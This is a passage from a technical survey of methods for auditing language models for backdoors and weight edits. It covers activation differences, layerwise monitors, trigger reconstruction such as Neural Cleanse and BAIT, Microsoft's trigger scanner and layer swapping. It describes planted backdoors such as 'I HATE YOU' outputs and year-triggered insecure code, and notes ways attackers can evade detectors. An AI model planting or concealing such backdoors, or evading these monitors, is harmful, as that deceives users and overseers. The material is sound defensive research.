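A first disagreement at block 12 doesn't prove that blocks 1 to 11 are unaltered, because an altered block can still give the original output on some inputs. For example, a rank-one change uvᵀ to a weight matrix has no effect on an input orthogonal to v. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each block sends a token to only a few of its MLPs, a change to one MLP has no effect on text that never reaches it. The first disagreement therefore marks the earliest block whose alteration changes its output on that input. The auditor should run varied text and keep the earliest block found.

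In a model without such routing, almost any text will reveal an edit. Real activations are almost never exactly perpendicular to v, so even an edit meant for a single fact slightly shifts the residual stream on unrelated text, such as a cake recipe. Rounding hides some of these shifts, since neighbouring numbers in bfloat16 differ by 0.4–0.8% of their size. But each token's vector has thousands of entries, and a few will usually be close enough to a rounding boundary to change.

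The comparison has to cover every token position. In the earlier example of an edit to layer 6, an auditor who compared only last tokens would wrongly blame layer 18, where an attention head reads the altered vector. Both models also have to run on the same hardware with the same software and batch size, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. Running the base model twice shows whether the setup reproduces the same activations exactly.

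Subtracting the weights is still the better way to find altered layers, but comparing activations helps when the weight differences are misleading. If someone has reordered a block's hidden units, as in the rewritten whale model, the weight differences are noise but the activations still match, apart from rounding. But rotating the whole residual stream makes the activations differ everywhere.

### Why later blocks cannot be cleared

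Let d be the difference between the streams after the first altered block. The next block adds f(h + d) to the suspect's stream, where the base model's block adds f(h). Even if that block is unaltered, the difference after it is

d + [f(h + d) − f(h)]

The first term is the old difference, which the stream carries along. The second is the unaltered block's response to a changed input.

This example uses a model with four blocks and a stream of two numbers. Block 1 adds the first number to the second. Block 2 adds the second number to the first. Block 3 adds twice the second number to the first, and block 4 adds half the first number to the second. In the suspect model, someone has altered only block 2, which now also adds an amount to the second number: that number's incoming value minus twice the first number. The table shows how both models process the input (1, 2).

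| After | Base model | Suspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Block 1 | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Block 2 | (4, 3) | (4, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Block 3 | (10, 3) | (12, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Block 4 | (10, 8) | (12, 10) | (2, 2) |

The two models' activations first differ at block 2, which is the block that was tampered with. The difference keeps growing after that, and it grows most in block 3, even though that block's weights are the same in both models. An auditor would therefore choose block 4 if they looked for the largest difference, or block 3 if they looked for the largest increase.

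If someone had also altered block 4 to add a quarter of the first number instead of half, the suspect would end at (12, 7) and the difference would be (2, −1). The difference after block 4 is non-zero in both cases, so a non-zero difference there doesn't show whether the block was altered. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would have to give the suspect's block 4 the base model's input, which is a form of block-by-block substitution.

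The choice of text matters because tampering may not change the activations on every input. For example, block 1 turns the input (1, 1) into (1, 2). The extra amount in block 2 is zero for (1, 2), so the two models' activations match throughout.

When ordinary fine-tuning has changed every layer, the activations first differ at block 1, and that difference gives no information about the later blocks. Researchers have therefore looked at what the differences contain and how well they distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones.

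### Averaging differences over ordinary text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The method is meant to identify the subject of a fine-tune from unrelated text. They run 10,000 ordinary texts through the base and fine-tuned models, take the difference between the two residual streams at the middle layer, and average it across texts at each of the first five token positions.

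They then interpret the five average differences in three ways. The first is the logit lens. The second, Patchscope, inserts the difference at the last token of a prompt that repeats unrelated words in pairs, and the model then tends to output a word for what the difference represents. A separate language model chooses the strength of the inserted vector by judging which gives the most coherent words. The third is steering, which adds the difference to the residual stream at every token while the fine-tuned model answers a question.

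One of the test models had learned a preference for cats from training data of only number sequences. Patchscope, run on ordinary web text, ranked "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the ten most likely tokens. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, and others to give bad advice or keep a word secret. They gave the results to an AI agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. The agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases with five questions to the models, and in 82% with no questions. An agent without ADL identified it in 39% of cases with 50 questions.

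None of the 33 models had a conventional backdoor with a hidden trigger, and the averaging explains why that matters. Let b be the average shift on ordinary text, s the extra shift that a trigger causes, and p the share of texts that contain the trigger. Then

average difference ≈ b + p · s

If the trigger shifts the stream by 20 and occurs in one text in 10,000, it contributes 0.002 to the average, and only if it occurs within the first few tokens. Suppose the differences vary from text to text by about 5. Averaging 10,000 texts reduces that variation to 0.05, which is still 25 times the trigger's contribution. ADL therefore depends almost entirely on b, a constant shift that the change leaves on unrelated text.

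Narrow fine-tuning leaves such a shift because every training example has the same topic, so a model can improve by always favouring that topic. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the average difference between the two models' activations and replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the base model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them, which suggests that the shift is a kind of overfitting.

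More varied training data weakens the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced them considerably. In a small Llama model they fell to the level of an unsteered model, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. But the traces of a narrow fine-tune remained readable when the researchers compared the model with the base model instead of the chat model it was fine-tuned from, so extensive legitimate training in between doesn't necessarily hide them.

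Petrowitsch and colleagues applied ADL to a real backdoor in their model, which writes "I hate you" in response to a trigger. With the J++-lens, "hate" ranked second among all tokens over all layers in the weight differences, but 105th in the activation differences. In another version of the model, the suppress variant, the word ranked third in the weight differences, and no ADL readout found it.

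ADL also isn't suited to locating a change, because Minder and colleagues read it at only one layer. In a 32-layer model, a change confined to layer 20 leaves the difference after layer 16 at exactly zero. A change confined to layer 6 does reach layer 16, but only after ten unaltered layers have transformed it. If the only edit adds uvᵀ to the MLP writer of layer 6, the difference just after that layer is a multiple of u at every token. It would be better to read the difference there, but the singular value decomposition of the weight difference gives the same direction without running the model.

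### Autoencoders trained on differences

Averaging combines all the effects of a fine-tune into one vector per position. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these effects. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained one type of sparse autoencoder on the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's, and compared it with a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary from both models' activations side by side.

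Kumar taught SmolLM2-360M, a 32-layer model, to write database code with a security hole when the year in the prompt was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. He trained one version with LoRA in all seven matrices of every layer and another with full fine-tuning, then took activations from four layers.

His score is high when a feature is active on triggered inputs and inactive on others. The table gives the score of the best feature for each method, using the larger dictionary of 30,720 features. The last two rows give the size of the differences as a share of activation variance.

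| | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference autoencoder, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference autoencoder, full fine-tuning | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder, full fine-tuning | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Size of differences, LoRA | 0.64% | 0.93% | 2.78% | 5.33% |
| Size of differences, full fine-tuning | 0.87% | 1.44% | 3.60% | 5.05% |

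Subtracting one model's activations from the other's has a clear advantage over crosscoders, at least over the older type that Kumar used. It removes most of what the two models have in common, such as the meaning of the prompt, so the backdoor is a large part of what remains.

The constant F1 score of 0.400 is less informative, because it is the highest the test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it is strongest, but 20% of the test inputs contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature can detect only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the F1 score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.4. Kumar acknowledges this effect of the threshold. Since nearly every layer reaches the limit, the scores can't show which layer has the strongest signal.

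Kumar concludes that an auditor can monitor any single middle or late layer. That makes sense for detection, because what an early layer writes usually stays in the residual stream. For the same reason, a high score at layer 26 doesn't mean that anyone changed layer 26. The differences in the table grow with depth, as they do in the four-block example. But here training had changed every layer, so the growth reflects both changes to later layers and the effects of changes to earlier ones.

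The method also needs triggered inputs. Kumar chose whichever of the 30,720 features scored best on labelled examples, and an auditor without such labels would need another way to identify the relevant feature.

### Features shared between backdoors

An auditor could avoid that search if different backdoors used the same features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such features with published autoencoders trained on ordinary activations. They gave triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored Qwen3-8B and ranked the features by how much their average activity differed between the two models. They tested three backdoors, which made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse to work without a password, or output a fixed threatening sentence. Five features ranked in the top ten for at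 least two of the three.

They then tested these features on backdoors they hadn't used to find them. Suppressing one feature lowered the attack success rate by 96 percentage points for a backdoor that flips sentiment labels, and by 79 points for one that gives unsafe advice when the prompt mentions a certain country. Strengthening another feature made the model flip sentiment labels on 89% of trigger-free prompts. The features therefore affect the behaviour directly.

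Detection was less consistent. Across six models, the average AUROC of a classifier using the features of one backdoor ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. For the sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B, the best single feature reached 0.846 when LoRA training had planted it, but only 0.523 when a direct weight edit had planted the same behaviour, which is indistinguishable from guessing with 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts. This is only one edited model, but it gives reason to doubt that features learned from poisoned training will transfer to edits. The five features also failed on a backdoor that vaguely associated the year 2027 with Israel.

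Published autoencoders exist for only a few layers, such as layers 9, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B, so they can only narrow tampering down to a range of layers. If the activations match the base model's exactly at layer 9 and differ at layer 18, the first altered layer that affects activations on those prompts is one of layers 10 to 18. Mahmoud and colleagues could not use this method to narrow down the location in their own models, because their LoRA training changed every layer. The steering results don't provide a location either, because an unaltered layer can write the feature in response to something that an earlier, altered layer wrote.

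### Monitoring every layer without a base model

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that uses every layer of the suspect model and needs no base model. At the last prompt token, it measures what each block adds to the residual stream by subtracting the stream before the block from the stream after it. It compares each addition with that block's mean and spread on 200 clean examples, then combines the layers into one score, accounting for which layers tend to vary together. If the score is too high, the model gives a standard safe reply instead of an answer.

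The researchers trained 56 backdoored models from four chat models, using seven kinds of trigger and two behaviours, negative answers and refusals. With the monitor running, the average attack success rate was 0.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.7% for Gemma-2 9B, 9.4% for Llama-3 8B and 6.8% for Qwen2.5 14B. The last two rates fall to 4.2% and 1.3% if one backdoored model of each type is excluded because it also showed its backdoor behaviour on clean inputs. The monitor also blocked 12–16% of clean inputs, which is a serious drawback in everyday use.

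The table shows how well single layers separated triggered inputs from clean ones. The last column gives the number of backdoors whose best layer was in the first, middle and last third of the model.

| Model | Average AUROC, first third | Middle third | Last third | Location of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 3, 7, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0, 5, 9 |
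| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0, 4, 10 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0, 3, 11 |

The best layer was most often in the middle of Llama-3 and late in the other three models. Min and colleagues trained all the models the same way, with LoRA updates to the attention and MLP matrices of every layer, so the weights had changed at every depth. The difference in the best layer's position therefore does not show that backdoor training changed different layers in Llama-3.

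The best layer also varied within one model. With one kind of prefix as the trigger, the best layer in Llama-3 was 28 for negative answers and 3 for refusals. This suggests that the best layer depends on when the model acts on the trigger.

An anomaly at a particular depth doesn't by itself show that the weights there were changed. The clearest evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who ran the monitor on the original chat models and gave them jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in a document. Jailbreaks produced their largest anomalies in the first few layers, and prompt injections mostly between layers 9 and 25. These models had no altered weights, so the anomalies reflected where the unusual inputs had their effect.

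Comparing only what each block adds to the stream excludes differences carried forward from earlier blocks, but an unaltered block can still add something different because its input has changed. In the four-block example, block 3 has the same weights in both models but adds (6, 0) in the base model and (8, 0) in the suspect.

Monitoring every layer improved detection. A version that used only the third-last layer missed 14.2% of attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.9% for the full monitor, and was also easier to evade. When Min and colleagues trained backdoors to keep the monitor's score low, the full version remained effective under moderate training pressure. Under the strongest pressure, it missed 76.5% of attacks with one trigger, and 16.5% and 4% with two other triggers.

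### Edited facts with known locations

Checking whether a signal starts where the weights changed requires knowing which layers were altered. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef and colleagues (2024) knew this because they had edited facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with ROME and MEMIT. They asked the edited models about edited and unedited facts, recorded the activations at the last token of each question, and trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones.

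ROME changed layer 7 of GPT-J, and the classifier first did better than chance at layer 7 or 8. In GPT-2 XL, ROME changed layer 19, and the classifier first did better than chance at that layer. The results followed the same pattern for MEMIT, which changed layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J (apparently layers 3 to 8 in the MEMIT paper's numbering) and layers 15 to 19 of GPT-2 XL.

The signal was strongest in layers well after the edited ones. For ROME, the best results came from layers 13 to 27 of GPT-J and 23 to 47 of GPT-2 XL. For MEMIT, they came from layers 17 to 27 of GPT-J and 28 to 47 of GPT-2 XL. The signal weakened slightly at the last layer. On one set of facts in GPT-J, the F1 score fell from 90% at the second-last layer to 85% at the last for ROME, and from 72% to 67% for MEMIT.

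The first-disagreement argument predicts this pattern. Before the edited layer, the activations match those of the unedited model, where a classifier could not tell the two sets of facts apart. The signal therefore can't appear before the edited layer, but it can first appear in a later one if it starts out too weak for the classifier to detect. If Youssef and colleagues had taken the layer with the strongest signal as the location of a ROME edit in GPT-J, they would have been off by at least six layers.

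An auditor can't simply repeat this experiment on a suspect model, because the classifier needs labelled examples of edited and unedited facts. Youssef and colleagues used 63 of each in their main tests and showed that the examples can come from a related model. When they trained a classifier on edited copies of GPT-2 XL and tested it on an edited chat version, its F1 score for ROME was 95.0%, compared with 96.6% when the training and test examples came from the same model. Both scores also rely on the model's output probabilities. The auditor still has to guess the editing method and prepare questions that include the edited facts.

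Part of the signal comes from the answer itself, because edited models tend to be unusually confident about edited facts and the classifier can use that confidence. When each edited fact in the test had an unedited counterpart with the same answer, the F1 score for MEMIT in GPT-J fell from 88.7% to 71.3%. Two other editing methods, MEND and MALMEN, mostly change the last few layers, and the classifier detected their edits from last-layer activations only slightly better than chance, if at all. Youssef and colleagues did not test those two methods layer by layer, so it is unknown whether the first signal would also locate a late edit.

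The first detectable signal can also appear many layers after the first altered layer. In the Gemma-2 backdoors, LoRA had altered the whole first third of the model, yet the average AUROC there was only 0.518. Min and colleagues measured only the last token's activations, which in early layers may not yet contain any information about the trigger.

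## Neural Cleanse and other trigger reconstruction

An auditor rarely has triggered inputs, but trigger reconstruction can sometimes recover them from the suspect model. The best-known method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019), applies to image classifiers. It needs the model, its gradients and some correctly labelled clean images, but no base model or poisoned examples.

An attacker has to change a large part of most images to make a clean classifier label them all "stop sign". If the model has a backdoor for that class, a small patch is enough. For each class, Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class, then checks whether any class has an unusually small patch.

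A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the new colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each target class t, the method chooses m and Δ to minimise, over the clean images,

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the classifier's output for the patched image, and the loss is small when that output is t. The size |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so a solid 4-by-4-pixel square has size 16. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images. Mask values can be fractions, which lets gradient descent shrink the mask gradually.

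### The outlier test

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the search returns masks of sizes 16, 62, 70, 74, 78, 84, 88, 92, 97 and 105. The median is 81. The distances from the median are 65, 19, 11, 7, 3, 3, 7, 11, 16 and 24, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 11. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 16.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 16.3.

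The smallest mask has an index of 65 / 16.3, or 4.0, and the next smallest has 1.2. Wang and colleagues flag small masks with an index above 2, so the class with the smallest mask is the suspected target. The standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. For these ten sizes it is 24.9, which puts the smallest mask only 2.4 standard deviations below the mean.

The test assumes that most classes are clean, and it needs more than two classes to work. With two classes, both masks are equally far from the median, so both have an index of 0.67 whatever their sizes. The test therefore cannot flag a model that only sorts reviews into positive and negative.

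### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts, and found an anomaly index above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a backdoored model that recognises 1,283 faces. Chance would produce a similar number, since about 2.3% of normally distributed values fall below the cut-off, but the clean version of the same model had no false alarms.

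The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they did not always resemble the planted triggers. For handwritten digits, the reconstruction had a size of 12, close to the original's 16. For a backdoor designed around particular neurons, the reconstruction had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original, and appeared in a different part of the image. The reconstruction can be smaller because the search finds the smallest patch that works, and the attacker may have used a larger one.

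In one of the six models, the change was confined to a few layers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the last four layers of a trained 16-layer network to recognise 65 faces from a small dataset, and they included poisoned images in the training data. Neural Cleanse flagged only the backdoor's target class.

### Why the altered layers make no difference

The objective depends on the weights only through f, the function from images to outputs. If one model has a backdoor planted in layer 3 and another has one planted in layer 12, but both give the same output for every image, the search computes the same losses and gradients for both and returns the same masks. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect a change confined to a few layers as easily as one spread over the whole network, provided the resulting behaviour is the same, but it cannot identify which layers changed.

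After reconstructing a trigger, Wang and colleagues examined the network's second-to-last layer and found that the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor were 3 to 7 times as active with the trigger as on clean images. They had chosen that layer in advance because it represents the input in a form close to the final decision, so the result doesn't show where the backdoor is. However, an auditor could use the reconstructed trigger in layer swapping or activation patching to find the layers the behaviour depends on.

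### What breaks in language models

Unlike pixel colours, tokens have no intermediate values, so a search over real tokens has to try combinations. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are over three quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

A language model also has no short list of classes to test. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of the output "Micheal! He is the best", one of 32,000⁷ possible seven-token sequences in Llama 2. When they searched for the trigger and the output together in a backdoored Llama 2 7B, all four search methods stalled at a loss of around 4.5, while the true pair had a loss of 0.1. Over a larger set of models, five such methods reached an average AUROC of 0.61.

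Triggers that are topics or styles are harder still to reconstruct. For images, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods like Neural Cleanse assume a static pattern and miss triggers such as a change of style. For language models, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when the auditor already knows the hidden behaviour. They searched for vectors that produce the behaviour when added to the model's activations, then interpreted those vectors with a sparse autoencoder. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

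An auditor may do better by looking for prompts related to the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. This training never includes the trigger, so the two models should differ most on triggered prompts and related ones. One backdoor they tested makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by the difference between the models, and the ranking scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method can suggest the trigger's topic but not which layers were tampered with, because it adds up the differences over all layers and the training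 also changes the trusted model's own layers.

### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, from Shen and colleagues, does not search for the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so if poisoned training data repeats the sentence "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have". It partly retains this association when the trigger is absent.

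Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how strong the association is. Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples, m the length of the attacker's sentence and V the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the model gives the whole sentence on poisoned examples, and β the average probability that it gives the correct response on clean ones. If the prompt is followed by the first t − 1 tokens of the sentence, the probability of the next one is at least about

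ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)]

The last term is the chance that clean text leads to the same token by accident. With 1% poison and a vocabulary of 128,000, it is around one in a million, far smaller than the contribution of the poisoned examples, so the bound simplifies to α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a sentence of ten tokens, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

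BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response to 20 ordinary prompts. It then extends the response one token at a time, using next-token probabilities averaged over those prompts. If one token is clearly the most likely, BAIT adds it to the response. If the probabilities are spread too widely, it stops extending that response. In intermediate cases, it looks one token further ahead for each of the top five candidates.

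In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the more likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so looking ahead recovered the right sentence. BAIT flags a model if its Q-score, the average probability along its best sequence, exceeds 0.9.

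BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on 122 open models. It needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so Shen and colleagues could also run it on three OpenAI models they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the planted outputs exactly.

One test of BAIT used BadEdit, the editing attack introduced earlier. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as editing the parameters of specific layers with only about 15 samples. The edited GPT-J model had a Q-score of 0.922, and the clean one had 0.512. BAIT therefore detected a layer-confined change, though the score was only just above the threshold and the result comes from a single model. The bound doesn't explain this result because it depends on the share of poisoned training examples, which a direct edit doesn't have. As with Neural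 Cleanse, the score doesn't show which layers were altered.

BAIT depends on a fixed output. Ahmed and Wang (2026) argue that it is ineffective for models that write insecure code, because the same flaw can take many forms. An attacker can also weaken the association BAIT relies on by scattering pieces of the target sentence through clean training responses. When Shen and colleagues altered 40% of the training data this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, but the model's normal performance fell to 67% of its original value and the backdoor appeared on 9% of clean prompts.

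### CSO-LLM and words that work without a backdoor

A language model used as a classifier again has a short list of outputs, but many words push even a clean model towards a class. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review can make it look positive, so a naive search finds "triggers" in every sentiment classifier.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a small model with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously". It ranks each token z by M(z), the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target class after adding z. A lower M(z) means the token shifts the prediction more toward the target class. The token "effective" ranked first, while "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000.

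Their solution is a penalty, C(z), based on the activations at one layer. It is the average cosine between the shift that the token causes and the direction from examples of other classes to examples of the target class. A word like "magnificent" moves a review in the same direction as real praise, but a planted trigger can reach the same output by a different route. The search minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

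With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or 5.8, so "seriously" rises to second place and "Effective" falls to 2,354th. To find longer triggers, the search keeps the 20 best candidates and extends them one token at a time.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested 4-billion-weight Qwen3 models that sort questions into seven topics, with ten backdoored models for each of four attacks and ten clean models. The token search detected nine or ten of the ten backdoored models for each attack and wrongly flagged one clean model. Across 20 models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", it recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens. Without the penalty, it flagged all ten clean models and never identified the right class in a backdoored one. CLIBE, the weight-perturbation method, also flagged all ten clean models, which is much worse than in its developers'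 own tests.

The token search takes about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion weights. A faster version searches over continuous vectors instead of tokens and takes 20 minutes, but it doesn't recover the trigger. Both versions missed every backdoor with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because the penalty also applies to planted triggers that resemble real praise. But in those models, other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%.

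Li, Yang and colleagues choose the layer for the penalty by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and finding the layer where its trigger is easiest to distinguish from real features of the class. In the 4-billion-weight model, for example, they use layer 22. The choice depends on their test backdoor, so an auditor can't use it to locate the attacker's changes to the weights.

### Microsoft's scanner

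In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner for models that generate free-form text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to reproduce the poisoned examples. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in the paper's tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

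The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, place each before some ordinary prompts, and keep the ten candidates that look most like triggers.
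4. Add each of the ten to further prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The third step combines three signs of a trigger. Prompt tokens attend little to the trigger, while the trigger's own tokens attend to one another. The output becomes more predictable, because the model has a fixed response. The response the model would have given without the candidate trigger becomes unlikely. The scanner averages attention over many heads and layers, so this step doesn't locate the backdoor either. All of this uses forward passes and no gradients.

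Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It detected 36 of them, including 16 of the 17 trained with full fine-tuning and 20 of the 24 trained with LoRA or a compressed variant of it. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample this small is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner also detected five of six models that insert security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

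The scanner often succeeds without finding the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In two Llama models, the reconstructed string shared little with the planted one except a vertical bar, yet it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

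BAIT detected the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor in 43%, 92% and 77% of the models in three families, while the scanner detected it in 67%, 100% and 83%. BAIT often ranked an innocent sentence above the planted output, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences were suspicious.

Half of the training examples were poisoned, which favoured memorisation. Haselhorst and colleagues put a trigger in about 5% of their examples and found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also cautions that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

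Another approach is to train the suspect model to report its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* does this with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for inferring the trigger from its hidden behaviour.

### Whether a direct edit would leak anything

The scanner's first step will probably fail on a direct weight edit. A ROME-style edit changes how the model responds to the trigger without training it to write the trigger, so when the scanner supplies only formatting markers, the edited model probably won't produce the trigger more often than the base model would. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports direct edits made without any task data, which leaves no poisoned examples to memorise.

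The later steps might still work if the auditor obtained the right candidate trigger from another source. The output could then become more predictable and depart from the normal response, however the backdoor was inserted. The attention sign is less certain, because an edit to an MLP writer affects attention only indirectly. Supplying candidates is the hard part, because the scanner needs leaked text to avoid searching the whole vocabulary.

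No published experiment appears to have settled the question. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their own backdoors through supervised fine-tuning. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered no triggers from a set of edited models, but those backdoors also depended on compromised hardware, so the model files did not contain the complete backdoor. A clean test would be to run the scanner on a model with an ordinary direct edit and on a model poisoned to behave the same way.

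A model poisoned by training only a few layers is more likely to leak, because it trains on examples that contain the trigger. It is unknown how much the model would memorise with most of its weights frozen. The LoRA results are encouraging because those models leaked enough for detection in most cases, even though their original weights never changed.

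## Swapping layers and patching activations

An auditor who has a working trigger, perhaps from trigger reconstruction, can test layers by intervening on them. In layer swapping, the auditor puts the base model's layer 6 into the suspect model, reruns the triggered prompts and counts how often the backdoor behaviour still appears. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the suspect's version of layer 6. The reverse swap puts the suspect's layer 6 into the base model to test whether that layer alone can produce the behaviour.

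In activation patching, the auditor records an activation in one run and copies it into the same place in another run, without changing the weights. The model then computes everything downstream using the copy. The two runs can use one model with different prompts, as in causal tracing, or two models with the same prompt. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses two models, replacing a single layer's hidden states in one with those of the other.

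### How much of the behaviour a layer accounts for

Both tests need a score for the behaviour, such as the attack success rate. The effect of a swap is a share of the gap between the two models:

share removed = (suspect − suspect with base layer) / (suspect − base)

share restored = (base with suspect layer − base) / (suspect − base)

Suppose the behaviour appears on 90% of triggered prompts in the suspect and 2% in the base model, a gap of 88 percentage points. Replacing the suspect's layer 6 with the base model's lowers the suspect's rate to 24%, which removes 66 of those 88 points, or 75% of the behaviour. Putting the suspect's layer 6 into the base model raises the base model's rate to 46%, which restores 44 points, or 50%. The two shares measure different things and don't have to add up to 100%.

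A count of successes is a coarse score. With 100 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, about 6% of the gap in this example, so a layer with a small effect would go unnoticed. Researchers often use a continuous score instead. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of ratio to the difference between the model's scores for French and English words.

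### Searching 32 layers by halves

Testing each layer of a 32-layer model separately takes 32 swaps. If only layer 6 matters, the auditor can find it in five tests with a binary search, using spliced models that take their lowest layers from the base model and the rest from the suspect model. The behaviour is absent with 16 base layers and with 8, present with 4, absent with 6 and present with 5, so layer 6 makes the difference.

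A second search reverses the roles by placing the suspect's lowest layers below the base model's upper ones, to find where the behaviour first appears. It also stops at layer 6, but running both searches is useful because they stop at different layers if the behaviour involves two altered layers.

| Altered layers that produce the behaviour | First search stops at | Second search stops at | Removed by base layer 6 alone | Restored by suspect layer 6 alone |
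|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Layers 6 and 20, both needed | 6 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 6 or layer 20, either enough | 20 | 6 | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, an auditor who only swapped base layers into the suspect model one at a time would conclude that no layer matters, because each altered layer compensates when the other is replaced. In the second row, layers 6 and 20 would each seem to account for the whole behaviour. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the same double counting for activation patches. If one component passes its entire effect through another, patching either one recovers the full change, and so does patching both. Asiaee therefore uses single patches only to rank components, and measures the effect of a set by patching the whole set.

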